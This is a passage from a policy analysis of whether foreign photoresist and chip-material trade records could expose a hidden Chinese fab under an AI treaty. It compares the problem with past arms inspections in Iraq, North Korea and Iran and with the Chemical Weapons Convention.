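Imports of the second material in the ranking could fall before China can replace it. In December 2026 Nikkei reported that Nissan Chemical would build a plant in Jiangsu province to make antireflective coatings and related multilayer lithography materials. Ifeng Technology's *Nissan Chemical Invests 10 Billion Yen in a Plant in China* (2026) puts the cost at about 10 billion yen ($62 million). The company set up a wholly owned subsidiary in September, which is due to begin mass production by 2030.

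Nissan supplies China from Japan and South Korea. Once the Jiangsu plant opens, customs records in those countries would show falling shipments even if Chinese fabs were using as much Nissan coating as before. Anyone relying on trade statistics alone might conclude that China had replaced the product, or that its fabs were making fewer chips. A material balance would count the coating as domestic output instead of an import. The plant might still import ingredients, since it could mix polymers from Japan.

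Nissan would still have records of its sales. It plans to coordinate the plant with its Japanese sites so that the Chinese operation doesn't hold all the important supply-chain information, presumably to protect its business secrets. This could also leave useful sales records in Japan, where a treaty partner could ask for them. Records held only in China would be harder to obtain, because Chinese law requires companies to get government approval before giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies. The treaty would need to settle in advance whether inspectors could see those records.

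The restriction to older chip generations may not keep the plant's materials out of newer chips. According to SEMI's profile *Nissan Chemical Corporation*, Nissan also makes EUV materials but does not plan to make them in Jiangsu, because governments are scrutinising exports of advanced chip technology. But a 28-nanometre process and SMIC's 7-nanometre process both use ArF immersion scanners, so some coatings designed for the older process might work on the newer one, perhaps after adjustment. Inspectors couldn't assume that everything the plant sold went into older chips, and would need to know which products it sold and who bought them.

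Sumitomo Bakelite and Panasonic Industry are also adding capacity for semiconductor materials in China, according to Ifeng Technology. BASF of Germany has agreed to build an electronic-materials plant in Nanjing, due to open in late 2028. Gasgoo's *BASF to Build New Electronic Materials Production Base in Nanjing* (2026) describes the project as combining local production with technology transfer and work with Chinese customers. That could help Chinese engineers learn to make the materials themselves. But a local supply of BASF products, like continued imports, could make Chinese fabs slower to test materials from Chinese suppliers.

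Foreign ownership might not last either. A parent company could sell its Chinese plant to a local partner, as foreign firms in other industries have done, and the new owner would take over the customer list. If the plant could make its own polymers by then, the foreign supplier would have no more sales to report.

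## At what point would import records stop revealing a hidden fab?

Foreign sales records can expose a hidden fab only while the fab relies on foreign sellers. That reliance could last until China can make every chip material itself, or it could end years earlier. Which happens depends on how little a hidden fab needs and how far its government would go to supply it.

### One missing material, or one lorry-load

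The argument that import records would stay useful for a long time is that a fab cannot run if any of its supplies is missing. Suppose China made everything except the ArF resist for the hardest layers. A hidden fab would still have to keep buying that resist abroad. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) compares resist to ink cartridges for a printer. The state would need a secret source for every material it still imported, because inspectors could find the fab through a single one that it failed to hide. On this reasoning, import records would stay useful until China could make the last material itself, probably in the second half of the 2030s.

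Import records could stop revealing a hidden fab well before China becomes self-sufficient, because the fab would be tiny compared with the country's chip industry. The fab imagined earlier needs about 4,200 litres of ArF immersion resist a year, against about 42,000 for SMIC's advanced lines. Chinese suppliers could meet its entire demand with 9 per cent of the combined market, a share too small to make China independent of imports.

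Commercial fabs also turn down Chinese resist for reasons that a secret programme could partly ignore. China still makes Huawei's AI chips, although the US House Select Committee on the CCP cites yields of 5 to 20 per cent for them, against 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) judged in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Chinese advanced logic fabs would not be viable without subsidies, but that these were small compared with what China has spent on electric cars, steel and solar panels.

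There is a limit to how bad the chemicals can be, because losses multiply from layer to layer. Suppose a Chinese resist spoiled an extra 5 per cent of the chips at each of 35 coats:

0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.17

A 20 per cent yield would fall to about 3 per cent, or two working chips per wafer, but the hidden fab would still make about 120,000 chips a year. If the resist spoiled an extra 10 per cent at each coat, only 2.5 per cent of the otherwise good chips would survive, and the fab would need three wafers for every working chip. So a state could use a mediocre resist on every layer, but not a poor one. It would more likely use Chinese resist where it worked and save Japanese resist for the rest. If Chinese resist worked for 25 of the 35 coats, the fab would need to import 1,200 litres instead of 4,200.

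For any one material, then, import records would miss the fab when:

undeclared domestic output + hidden stocks + diverted supplies + smuggled supplies ≥ the hidden fab's demand

The state has to satisfy this for every material at once, but it can use a different route for each.

### Stocks laid in before the treaty

A state could stockpile much of what a fab uses before the treaty took effect. Neon, argon and krypton are inert, so they last as long as the cylinder doesn't leak. Silicon wafers do not decay, although old ones may need cleaning again, and 60,000 would fit in 2,400 boxes of 25. Hydrogen fluoride is harder to stockpile. Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers* points out that it is toxic and needs expensive handling, so a fab may have no room for extra.

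Bare photomask blanks keep for years, but some suppliers sell them already coated with resist. Qian, Chan and colleagues (2002) warned in *Photomask blank shelf-life study on e-beam chemically amplified resists* that the shelf life of coated blanks would strongly affect how accurately mask makers could control line widths. A state planning ahead would store bare blanks and coat them itself.

Photoresist is the main obstacle to stockpiling, but estimates of its shelf life vary. The shortest is the three to six months given earlier for high-end resist. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times put it at six to twelve months and called large-scale stockpiling unrealistic. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* allows 13 months for most of the company's resists, but these are not the ArF immersion products that advanced fabs use. All these periods are cautious because suppliers set them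 for customers who care about yield. A hidden fab could keep using resist past its date if it accepted more faulty chips.

A six-month stockpile of materials would make 360,000 chips at a 20 per cent yield, and a one-year stockpile would make 720,000. A serious violation might take 500,000 to 800,000 chips like Huawei's. A stockpile might therefore be enough for one violation if the fab were already built and tested when the treaty began, but it could not keep the fab running for several years.

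Chinese companies have stockpiled on a large scale before. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, as fabs bought machines that the rules still allowed. The committee also cites an analysis that found stockpiled foreign components in every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip. If a treaty obliged resist makers to hand over their sales records for the two years before it began, inspectors could check for stockpiling by looking for a surge that ordinary production did not explain.

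### Bottles that leave a declared fab

A company could move goods from a permitted site to a forbidden one without smuggling anything across a border. Patel and colleagues, who described the wafer bridge between two SMIC buildings, give other examples. Pengjin High-Tech was allowed to import most Western tools and was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic company on the US trade blacklist known as the Entity List. A buyer could also have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab. Patel and colleagues inferred from these arrangements that the neighbours would share equipment, but did not document a particular transfer.

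Three years earlier, Khan had rated the risk of diversion as low. There was no precedent for it in China, and chipmaking machines are room-sized and easily damaged. Resist is easier to move because it comes in bottles that one person can carry.

A declared fab could order more resist than it needed and write off the difference as waste. That would be believable, since even TSMC received a bad batch in 2019, according to Wccftech. By the earlier estimate, the hidden fab could run on a tenth of the resist that SMIC's advanced lines use, so inspectors would have to know those lines' true consumption to better than 10 per cent. If memory and older logic fabs also diverted a little, the share missing from each fab would be smaller.

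Once China makes some usable resist, a declared fab could hide the diversion completely. It would use undeclared Chinese resist on its easier layers and send the better Japanese resist it saved to the hidden fab. Its imports would still match its wafer count.

Inspectors could counter some of this by visiting declared fabs, but a treaty would have to secure much better terms than US officials have had for such visits. Their checks on exported equipment need the Chinese authorities' permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

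### Smugglers and front companies

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes some of the methods in US criminal cases. One group allegedly exported chips through a Florida property company, and another relabelled Nvidia hardware with an invented brand and declared it as adapters.

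Resist would be harder to smuggle than chips in some respects. Chips keep for years, and Epoch AI describes dozens of vendors reselling them inside China. Resist needs temperature-controlled storage, has a short life that requires repeated deliveries, and comes from a handful of makers, which often work with a fab's engineers to fit the product to its process. Epoch AI's median assumption is that about a quarter of smuggled computing power is detected. If inspectors had the same chance of catching each resist delivery, a fab that took four deliveries a year would have a 32 per cent chance of escaping notice for one year (0.75⁴) and a 10 per cent chance for two (0.75⁸). The true rate for resist could be quite different, but each delivery would give inspectors another chance to catch the smuggler.

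Front companies have worked best where the buyer needed no factory. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered nearly three million pieces of silicon from TSMC that ended up with Huawei, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A designer needs no machines of its own to place such an order. But a buyer of ArF immersion resist ought to have an immersion scanner, so a supplier that checked its customers would suspect a newly registered trading company. A front company buying resist would probably have to be a working fab or an established distributor.

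A hidden fab might not need a front company if it shared a backer with its suppliers. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei controls companies in materials, equipment and chip manufacturing. TrendForce reports that a Huawei-linked fund also invested 300 million yuan in Xuzhou B&C, the company that makes its own resist ingredients. There is no sign that B&C supplies a secret fab, but a sale between companies with a common backer would leave no trace abroad.

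Foreign suppliers may break the controls themselves. In the best-documented breach of the equipment controls, the American toolmaker Applied Materials sent ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, to South Korea for assembly and then on to SMIC without the required licence. BIS, the US export-control agency, valued the shipments at $126 million and fined the company $252 million. Tom's Hardware counts 56 exports or attempted exports between November 2020 and July 2022. The BIS case file quotes the company's internal documents, so the seller's records existed and investigators eventually got them. But the penalty came in February 2026, more than three years after the last shipment, and a hidden fab could have made all the chips it needed by then.

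### Sellers outside the treaty

One unreported seller would be enough to supply the hidden fab, so every country that makes the material would need to join the treaty. Khan listed the smallest groups of countries that could enforce export controls on particular items, and a reporting system would need roughly the same members. The group for ArF immersion and EUV resists is Japan, the United States and South Korea. For 300-millimetre wafers, it is Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

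South Korea is the most likely gap in tracking resist imports. It now has a complete supply chain for the ArF type and could replace Japanese deliveries to China, according to Shi, the Huxiu writer who disputed the rumours of a Japanese ban. If South Korea stayed outside the treaty, China could legally buy all of the hidden fab's resist there. Japan's recorded sales would then fall, and inspectors could easily mistake the drop for progress by Chinese suppliers.

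### Whose records are they?

An exporting government can require its companies to report sales without China's consent. But China controls its own import statistics, and the ones it publishes are already hard to interpret. Shi gives 8,900 tonnes of Japanese photoresist for January to May 2026, while the i-Media commentary, also citing Chinese customs, gives 21,100 tonnes. Imports at Shi's rate would come to about that much over a full year, so i-Media may have mistaken an annual total for a five-month one. A widely shared post claimed that imports of chip-grade resist had collapsed to 111 tonnes in the first quarter.

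Japanese companies' own ledgers list the product and the buyer, so they would be much more useful to inspectors than these totals. If one account of Japan's disputed rules on ArF and EUV resist is right, its licence files may already hold almost exactly what a treaty inspector would want to see. According to i-Media, the rules extended the approval period from 30 to 90 days and required about 110 Chinese companies to report where the resist ended up.

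Foreign records still cover the resist only as far as the first Chinese buyer, so inspectors would need counts from inside China to find out whether that buyer used it or passed it on. China can also reduce the number of foreign records by discouraging imports, as Chan and Yamaguchi describe it doing when it required deposits on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane.

### Do export controls shorten the life of the signal?

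Restrictions give Chinese fabs a reason to replace foreign suppliers, and there is some evidence that they respond. Chinese investors rushed to buy companies that could make photoresist while Tokyo was considering how to react to updated US controls, as Cao, Zhang and Pan reported in *Tech war* for the South China Morning Post. DIGITIMES's *China expedites photoresist localization to reduce Japan reliance* linked a similar push in January 2026 to the trade dispute with Japan. Japanese toolmakers are already losing business in China, where the combined sales of five large suppliers fell by 12 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to Wang (2026) in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*.

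But China wanted chip independence long before these controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with 138.7 billion yuan, and announced Made in China 2025 a year later. Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and imposed its broad controls on chipmaking in 2022. Khan acknowledged in 2021 that controls could speed up China's efforts, but noted that China's subsidies were already large.

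Both claims can be true, because the controls may have changed what the money was for. Khan reported that only 8 per cent of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies went to equipment and materials. According to i-Media, 70 per cent of the 344 billion yuan in the third national fund will go to them. That figure comes from an opinion piece and may be too high, but even half as much would be a large shift. Comparing photoresist with equipment also gives rough support. Japan has kept selling photoresist, and Chinese suppliers still have less than 1 per cent of the ArF market. Equipment has faced much stricter controls, and its domestic share rose by ten percentage points in a single year. Some of the difference must be because resist is harder to make and has a smaller market.

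Export controls have probably shortened the time for which import records can reveal a hidden fab, though nobody knows by how much. Banning resist sales to China, as Khan proposed for other reasons, would be the worst choice for verification. The ban would help for a while, since any Japanese resist found in a Chinese fab would be evidence of a breach. But it would immediately end legal sales and their records, and Chinese fabs would have to get domestic resist to work. Allowing sales on condition that buyers and sellers report them would probably keep the records useful for longer.

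### How much the records could still show

Import records for finished resist will probably stop reliably revealing a hidden fab around 2030, several years before China can make every material. By about 2030, Chinese suppliers should be able to serve a fab of 5,000 wafers a month at a yield that a determined state would accept. Records of resin imports could remain useful for longer, but mainly as a check on Chinese resist makers. The dates below are rough, and a breakthrough at one Chinese resist maker could bring several of them forward.

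| What China still imports | Roughly when | What import records could show | How a hidden fab could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all ArF immersion resist | Now | Unknown buyers, and a gap of about 4,200 litres if inspectors know declared use to within 10 per cent | A year's stock, or diversion from declared fabs |
| About nine-tenths of it | Late 2020s | Unknown buyers, and very large hidden production | Chinese resist on most layers, at a low yield |
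| Resist for the hardest layers only | Around 2030 | Unusual orders for a few specialised products | About 1,200 litres a year or less, diverted or smuggled |
| Resins and photoacid generators, but no finished resist | Early to mid-2030s | How much resist Chinese companies could make in total | Undeclared sales by a Chinese resist maker |
| No materials | Second half of the 2030s | Nothing about materials | No need to |

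## What happened when earlier inspectors could no longer rely on imports?

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all bought supplies or parts abroad for secret weapons work and learned to make some of them at home. Their histories give some idea of what inspectors could still use once Chinese fabs no longer needed Japanese photoresist.

### Iraq's growth medium

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq said it had never had biological weapons, only a military research project employing ten people. But growing bacteria in bulk requires growth medium, a mixture of nutrients, and Iraq had bought large amounts of it from foreign suppliers.

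UNSCOM's figures appear in an April 1995 report (United Nations, 1995). An Iraqi state agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because medium spoils quickly once opened.

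Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq claimed it had sent the rest to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the medium and the paperwork after the war. It produced documents to support the story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

Later totals are slightly higher because they include other purchases. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces an account by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, reports that Iraq imported 42 tonnes before 1991 and that 20 tonnes were missing. By 2003 UN inspectors put the total at about 43 tonnes.

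The missing medium was one of several clues. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its evidence and tried to draw up a material balance for medium and equipment. According to FAS, the review strengthened suspicions about Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq said made animal feed. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons.

Iraq then submitted new accounts of how much agent it had made and how much medium it had used. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated these figures to explain the missing medium. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The import figures had helped to expose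 the programme, but it took Kamel's defection to reveal that Iraq had put the agents into weapons.

Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists had been developing a medium that needed no imports. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that the scientists had made it from by-products of corn and milk processing. Rihab Taha, who had led the biological weapons work, admitted that it would let Iraq evade the monitoring of medium. The group judged that it could grow anthrax, though less efficiently, but found no direct evidence that Iraq had used it for weapons. A hidden fab that used mediocre Chinese resist would likewise be accepting lower efficiency to evade monitoring.

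UNSCOM's plans took account of what Iraq could make itself. Inspectors inside the country were to concentrate on technologies Iraq had mastered, while import monitoring focused on those it had not. For example, Iraq could build some of its own chemical equipment but still had to import corrosion-resistant alloys.

Monitoring domestic production took far more work than monitoring imports. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, whose equipment could also grow bacteria. Inspectors had made more than 150 visits in about six months and were running 22 cameras at three sites. Kraatz-Wadsack concluded that unannounced inspections by experts were the most powerful tool, especially when the teams lived in the country.

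Inspectors never fully accounted for Iraq's imported growth medium. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, they could not verify the use or destruction of about 2,160 kilograms, roughly 5 per cent of what Iraq had imported. The White House argued in one document that this was enough to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax, and used it as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had produced biological weapons after 1991. Iraq had destroyed much of its material without inspectors present, so even a truthful account would have been hard to verify.

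### How the IAEA began to look for undeclared sites

The war also exposed a nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA had missed. Its inspectors had regularly checked Iraq's declared uranium while Iraq worked on enrichment in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Some of those buildings were at Tuwaitha, the complex the inspectors were visiting. Baker notes that the inspection system was designed around declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen it.

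The main reform was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that states can add to their existing agreements with the IAEA. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines and any factories that make centrifuge parts. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment and, if the IAEA asks, confirm imports that a seller's government has reported, so inspectors can compare the two accounts. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust for analysis.

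The IAEA now evaluates each state as a whole, roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare the state's reports with inspection results and with other information, such as news articles, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Some states also volunteer trade data, including shipping routes and transactions too small to require a declaration. Analysts can therefore check a suspicious purchase against several sources instead of relying on the size of the gap.

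Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system. That is encouraging, although an undiscovered plant would not appear in the record. The protocol is also voluntary, and neither North Korea nor Iran has ever brought one into force.

### North Korea's centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope that reactors and bombs use. In 2002 US intelligence discovered that North Korea was buying enough aluminium tubes for thousands of centrifuges, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Hagap (하갑) UGF*. The purchases showed that the programme was growing, but not where the centrifuges would go.

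Outsiders first saw a working enrichment plant in November 2010, when North Korea showed one to the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker. It held 2,000 centrifuges and was at Yongbyon, on the site of a building the IAEA had once monitored, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Enrichment* (2011).

Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts* reports that outsiders had seen North Korea import large quantities of centrifuge parts in the early 2000s, but few between then and 2013. Joshua Pollack, a proliferation analyst, and R. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that the country was making the parts itself. According to the article, it appeared to know how to make key parts by 2009.

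Fewer recorded imports could equally have meant better smuggling, so Pollack and Kemp also searched North Korean scientific journals, news reports and propaganda for evidence of domestic production. State media photographs showed lathes of the kind used to make rotors, the strong metal cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge. Other material suggested that the country was making, or learning to make, vacuum pumps, magnetic bearings and the special steel for the rotors, according to the Star Tribune.

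Pollack warned that if North Korea no longer imported these goods, policies based on export controls and intercepting shipments might no longer work, the Press Herald reported. Outsiders might also never be confident that they had located all the centrifuges, which could rule out a verifiable disarmament deal.

Satellites could still reveal changes at a plant once analysts knew where it was. Albright and Avagyan (2013), in *Recent Doubling of Floor Space at North Korean Gas Centrifuge Plant*, used them to show that the roof over the Yongbyon centrifuge hall had roughly doubled. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) estimates that the plant could have made about 540 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium by the end of 2020, enough for about 21 bombs at 25 kilograms each.

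Finding other plants was harder. In 2018 researchers and journalists publicly identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, but some experts thought the site might only make centrifuge parts. In September 2024 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through a centrifuge hall, without saying where it was. Analysts who compared the photographs with satellite images of Kangson thought the building matched. As at Yongbyon in 2010, some of the best evidence came from a plant that North Korea chose to show.

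### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) extends the argument beyond North Korea. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

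Such plants are also easy to hide. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) summarises Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, would fit in a school cafeteria, would run on a single diesel generator and would cost perhaps $20 million. Kemp wanted governments to rely less on blocking access to technology and put more effort into changing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

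Published replies to Kemp are scarce. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, published on LobeLog, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins broadly agreed that policy needed rebalancing, but doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided American specialists since 1945.

North Korea's record partly counts against this. It reportedly received its centrifuge technology from A.Q. Khan of Pakistan in the late 1990s, as Pollack notes in *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, and then imported parts for several years. Even if it could eventually have managed alone, it chose to buy abroad first, and those purchases gave foreign governments early warning. By Pollack and Kemp's dates, the tube purchases were discovered about seven years before North Korea could make key parts itself.

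### Iran's approved purchases and monitored workshops

Iran could already mine uranium and make centrifuges when it agreed a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with six world powers in 2015. Monitoring only its imports would have left a large gap, so the deal covered both purchases and domestic production.

Foreign companies could sell Iran goods on the international lists of nuclear and dual-use items (those with both civilian and nuclear uses) only through an approved purchasing channel. The company's government sent a proposal to the UN Security Council, a working group of the deal's parties reviewed it, and the Council approved or rejected the sale. After delivery, the exporting government could check that dual-use goods were where the buyer said they would be. Buying listed goods outside the channel was a violation even if nobody could prove what they were for.

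Iran declared the machines it used at home to make centrifuge rotors and bellows, the thin flexible joints between sections of a rotor. These included the same general type of lathe seen in the North Korean photographs. The IAEA monitored production with cameras and seals. It also tracked uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from mined ore, to the plant that converted it into other forms. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed hidden sources of both centrifuges and uranium.

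| Part of the deal | What it covered | Planned length | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing channel | Imports of listed nuclear and dual-use goods | 10 years | Ended with the return of UN sanctions in September 2025 |
| Centrifuge monitoring | Rotors, bellows and the machines that make them | 20 years | The IAEA lost access to its camera recordings in February 2021, and Iran removed cameras in June 2022 |
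| Mine and mill monitoring | All uranium ore concentrate, whether Iranian or imported | 25 years | The IAEA could not track new production after February 2021 |

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily. Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where it sent them. The IAEA later said it could not reconstruct the missing record.

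Inspectors lost more access in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. At the time, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By September the IAEA could no longer verify where that uranium was.

### How well the comparison fits chips

Growth medium is the closest parallel to photoresist, because a secret bioweapons plant has to keep buying growth medium just as a secret fab has to keep buying photoresist. Centrifuge parts are more like chipmaking machines, which a fab buys once and uses for years.

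However, Iraq's material balance was unusually easy to interpret because the country had bought almost 200 times as much growth medium as its hospitals used in a year. The hypothetical hidden fab would use only about a tenth as much resist as SMIC's advanced lines. Even with years of access, UN inspectors could not account for about 5 per cent of Iraq's medium, and an error of that size in SMIC's figures could hide half of the fab's resist use.

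Lapses in monitoring would do less lasting damage with resist than with centrifuges. A centrifuge Iran made in 2022 could still work many years later. High-end resist keeps for months, so if inspectors returned after two years, most of the resist a state had hidden in the meantime would be too old for good yields. Inspectors would still have to worry about the chips the state had already made.

Nuclear inspectors can also find traces that a fab would not leave. In 2003 Iran delayed IAEA sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Laboratories can measure the enrichment of a single particle, so a wipe from a wall can contradict a state's account of what it did there. An undeclared fab would give off solvents and fluorine compounds, but so do declared fabs and other factories. A sample of these chemicals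 probably wouldn't show that someone had made 7-nanometre chips.

A complete secret fab would be much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. Making a 7-nanometre wafer takes roughly 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a fab making 5,000 wafers a month would draw about 7 megawatts around the clock. It would also need lithography scanners and hundreds of other machines. Kemp's argument depends on a simple 1960s centrifuge design that many countries can copy, and no such design exists for advanced chipmaking.

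Size would help inspectors much less in finding a hidden line inside a declared fab, because the line could share the fab's power and water. Iraq and North Korea both did secret nuclear work at sites that inspectors already knew about.

Access might also last only as long as the state wanted it to. Iraq let inspectors in under sanctions after losing a war, but still threatened in 1995 to end its cooperation. Iran closed off its workshops once it was no longer getting what it wanted from the deal. China would be in a stronger position than either, so other governments would have less power to make it reopen a chemical plant to inspectors.

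UNSCOM insisted on a full account of Iraq's past purchases and technology because it needed a baseline for monitoring. Inspectors in China would need a similar baseline for photoresist. If they started before about 2030, they could check it against Japanese sales records, but once Chinese suppliers had taken over, they would have to build it from China's own declarations.

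## Could declarations and inspections of chemical plants replace import records?

Once most of the photoresist in Chinese fabs comes from Chinese plants, inspectors will need a way to check what those plants report. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, already has a system for inspecting chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections, including several a year in China. Its methods would need large changes to work for chips. OPCW inspectors mostly look for chemicals that should not be at a plant, while inspectors under an AI treaty would have to work out how much of a legal product had gone missing.

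### How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks factories

Many of the chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so the OPCW has to watch civilian industry as well as armies. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which are also dangerous but which factories use in very large quantities to make plastics and pesticides.

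A plant becomes liable to inspection at 10 kilograms a year for the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals, 1 or 10 tonnes for other Schedule 2 chemicals, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, according to *Thresholds* by India's National Authority CWC.

A further class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but might be able to. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a site to declare itself if, in the previous year, it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals by synthesis, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Plants that already handle these elements would be easier to convert to making nerve agents or mustard gas, which contain them. The declaration gives the site's owner, address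 and main activities, but only a broad range for its output, such as "under 1,000 tonnes".

The OPCW uses a computer to choose which of these plants to visit. The choice is random, but weighted to spread inspections around the world and to reflect what the OPCW knows about each plant. Each country also has a combined limit for these plants and Schedule 3 plants, which is three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 inspections a year, whichever is lower. Any country with more than 340 declared sites therefore has a limit of 20.

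That rule favours China, which has far more plants than any other member. It declared 1,450 sites for 2022, and 1,390 of them were large enough to be inspected, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Those 1,390 made up about 28 per cent of the world's inspectable sites. Inspectors making 20 random visits a year would reach the average Chinese plant about once every 70 years.

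Worldwide inspection coverage is also low. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) said it had inspected 137 of the 4,441 inspectable plants in the "other" class, or 3 per cent, and carried out 200 industry inspections of all kinds. In its latest budget decision, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would bring the total back to its level before the Covid-19 pandemic.

A visit to a plant in the "other" class lasts up to 24 hours, and the state gets at least 120 hours' notice. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can see its records only if the state agrees that this would help. Under "managed access", the host can protect trade secrets by putting away papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It can also limit chemical tests to showing whether a listed substance is present, so inspectors don't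 learn what else is in the sample. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six industry inspections in 2024.

The 200 inspections that year produced no formal "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance. But honest declarations evidently contain many mistakes. In 108 of the inspections, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration, and three plants turned out not to qualify for inspection because someone had filled in the forms wrongly.

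If a member suspects a secret weapons site, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, at short notice. The accused state can't refuse the inspection, although it can manage the inspectors' access. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. By the end of 2024, no state had asked for a challenge inspection. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not request one.

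### Why photoresist would slip through

The hidden fab imagined earlier needs about 4.2 tonnes of ArF immersion resist a year, and none of its suppliers would meet the convention's thresholds.

A resist maker would not have to declare its plant, even if it shipped 1,000 tonnes, because it mixes ingredients that other companies have made. The convention defines production as forming a chemical through a reaction, and the 200-tonne rule covers only synthesis. The UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), lists examples of processes that do not count as production.

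The ingredient makers do carry out reactions, but on a tiny scale. The hidden fab's resist contains about 150 kilograms of resin, and US rules exempt polymers from these declarations. Its photoacid generator would weigh about 17 kilograms. These compounds usually contain sulphur and fluorine, so the 30-tonne declaration threshold would apply. Even SMIC's advanced lines, with ten times the hidden fab's demand, need only about 170 kilograms a year, or about 0.6% of that threshold.

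Acids, silicon wafers and neon also go undeclared, in their case because they are not organic chemicals. A few chip materials do fall under the convention. Phosphorus oxychloride, which some fabs use to add phosphorus to silicon, is on Schedule 3, but makers of pesticides and flame retardants use far more of it. Plants that make fluorocarbon etching gases probably declare themselves under the fluorine rule, but their declarations would be of little use to a chip inspector. They give output only as a range, and the lowest range, "under 200 tonnes", extends to nearly 50 times the weight of resist the hidden fab uses in a year.

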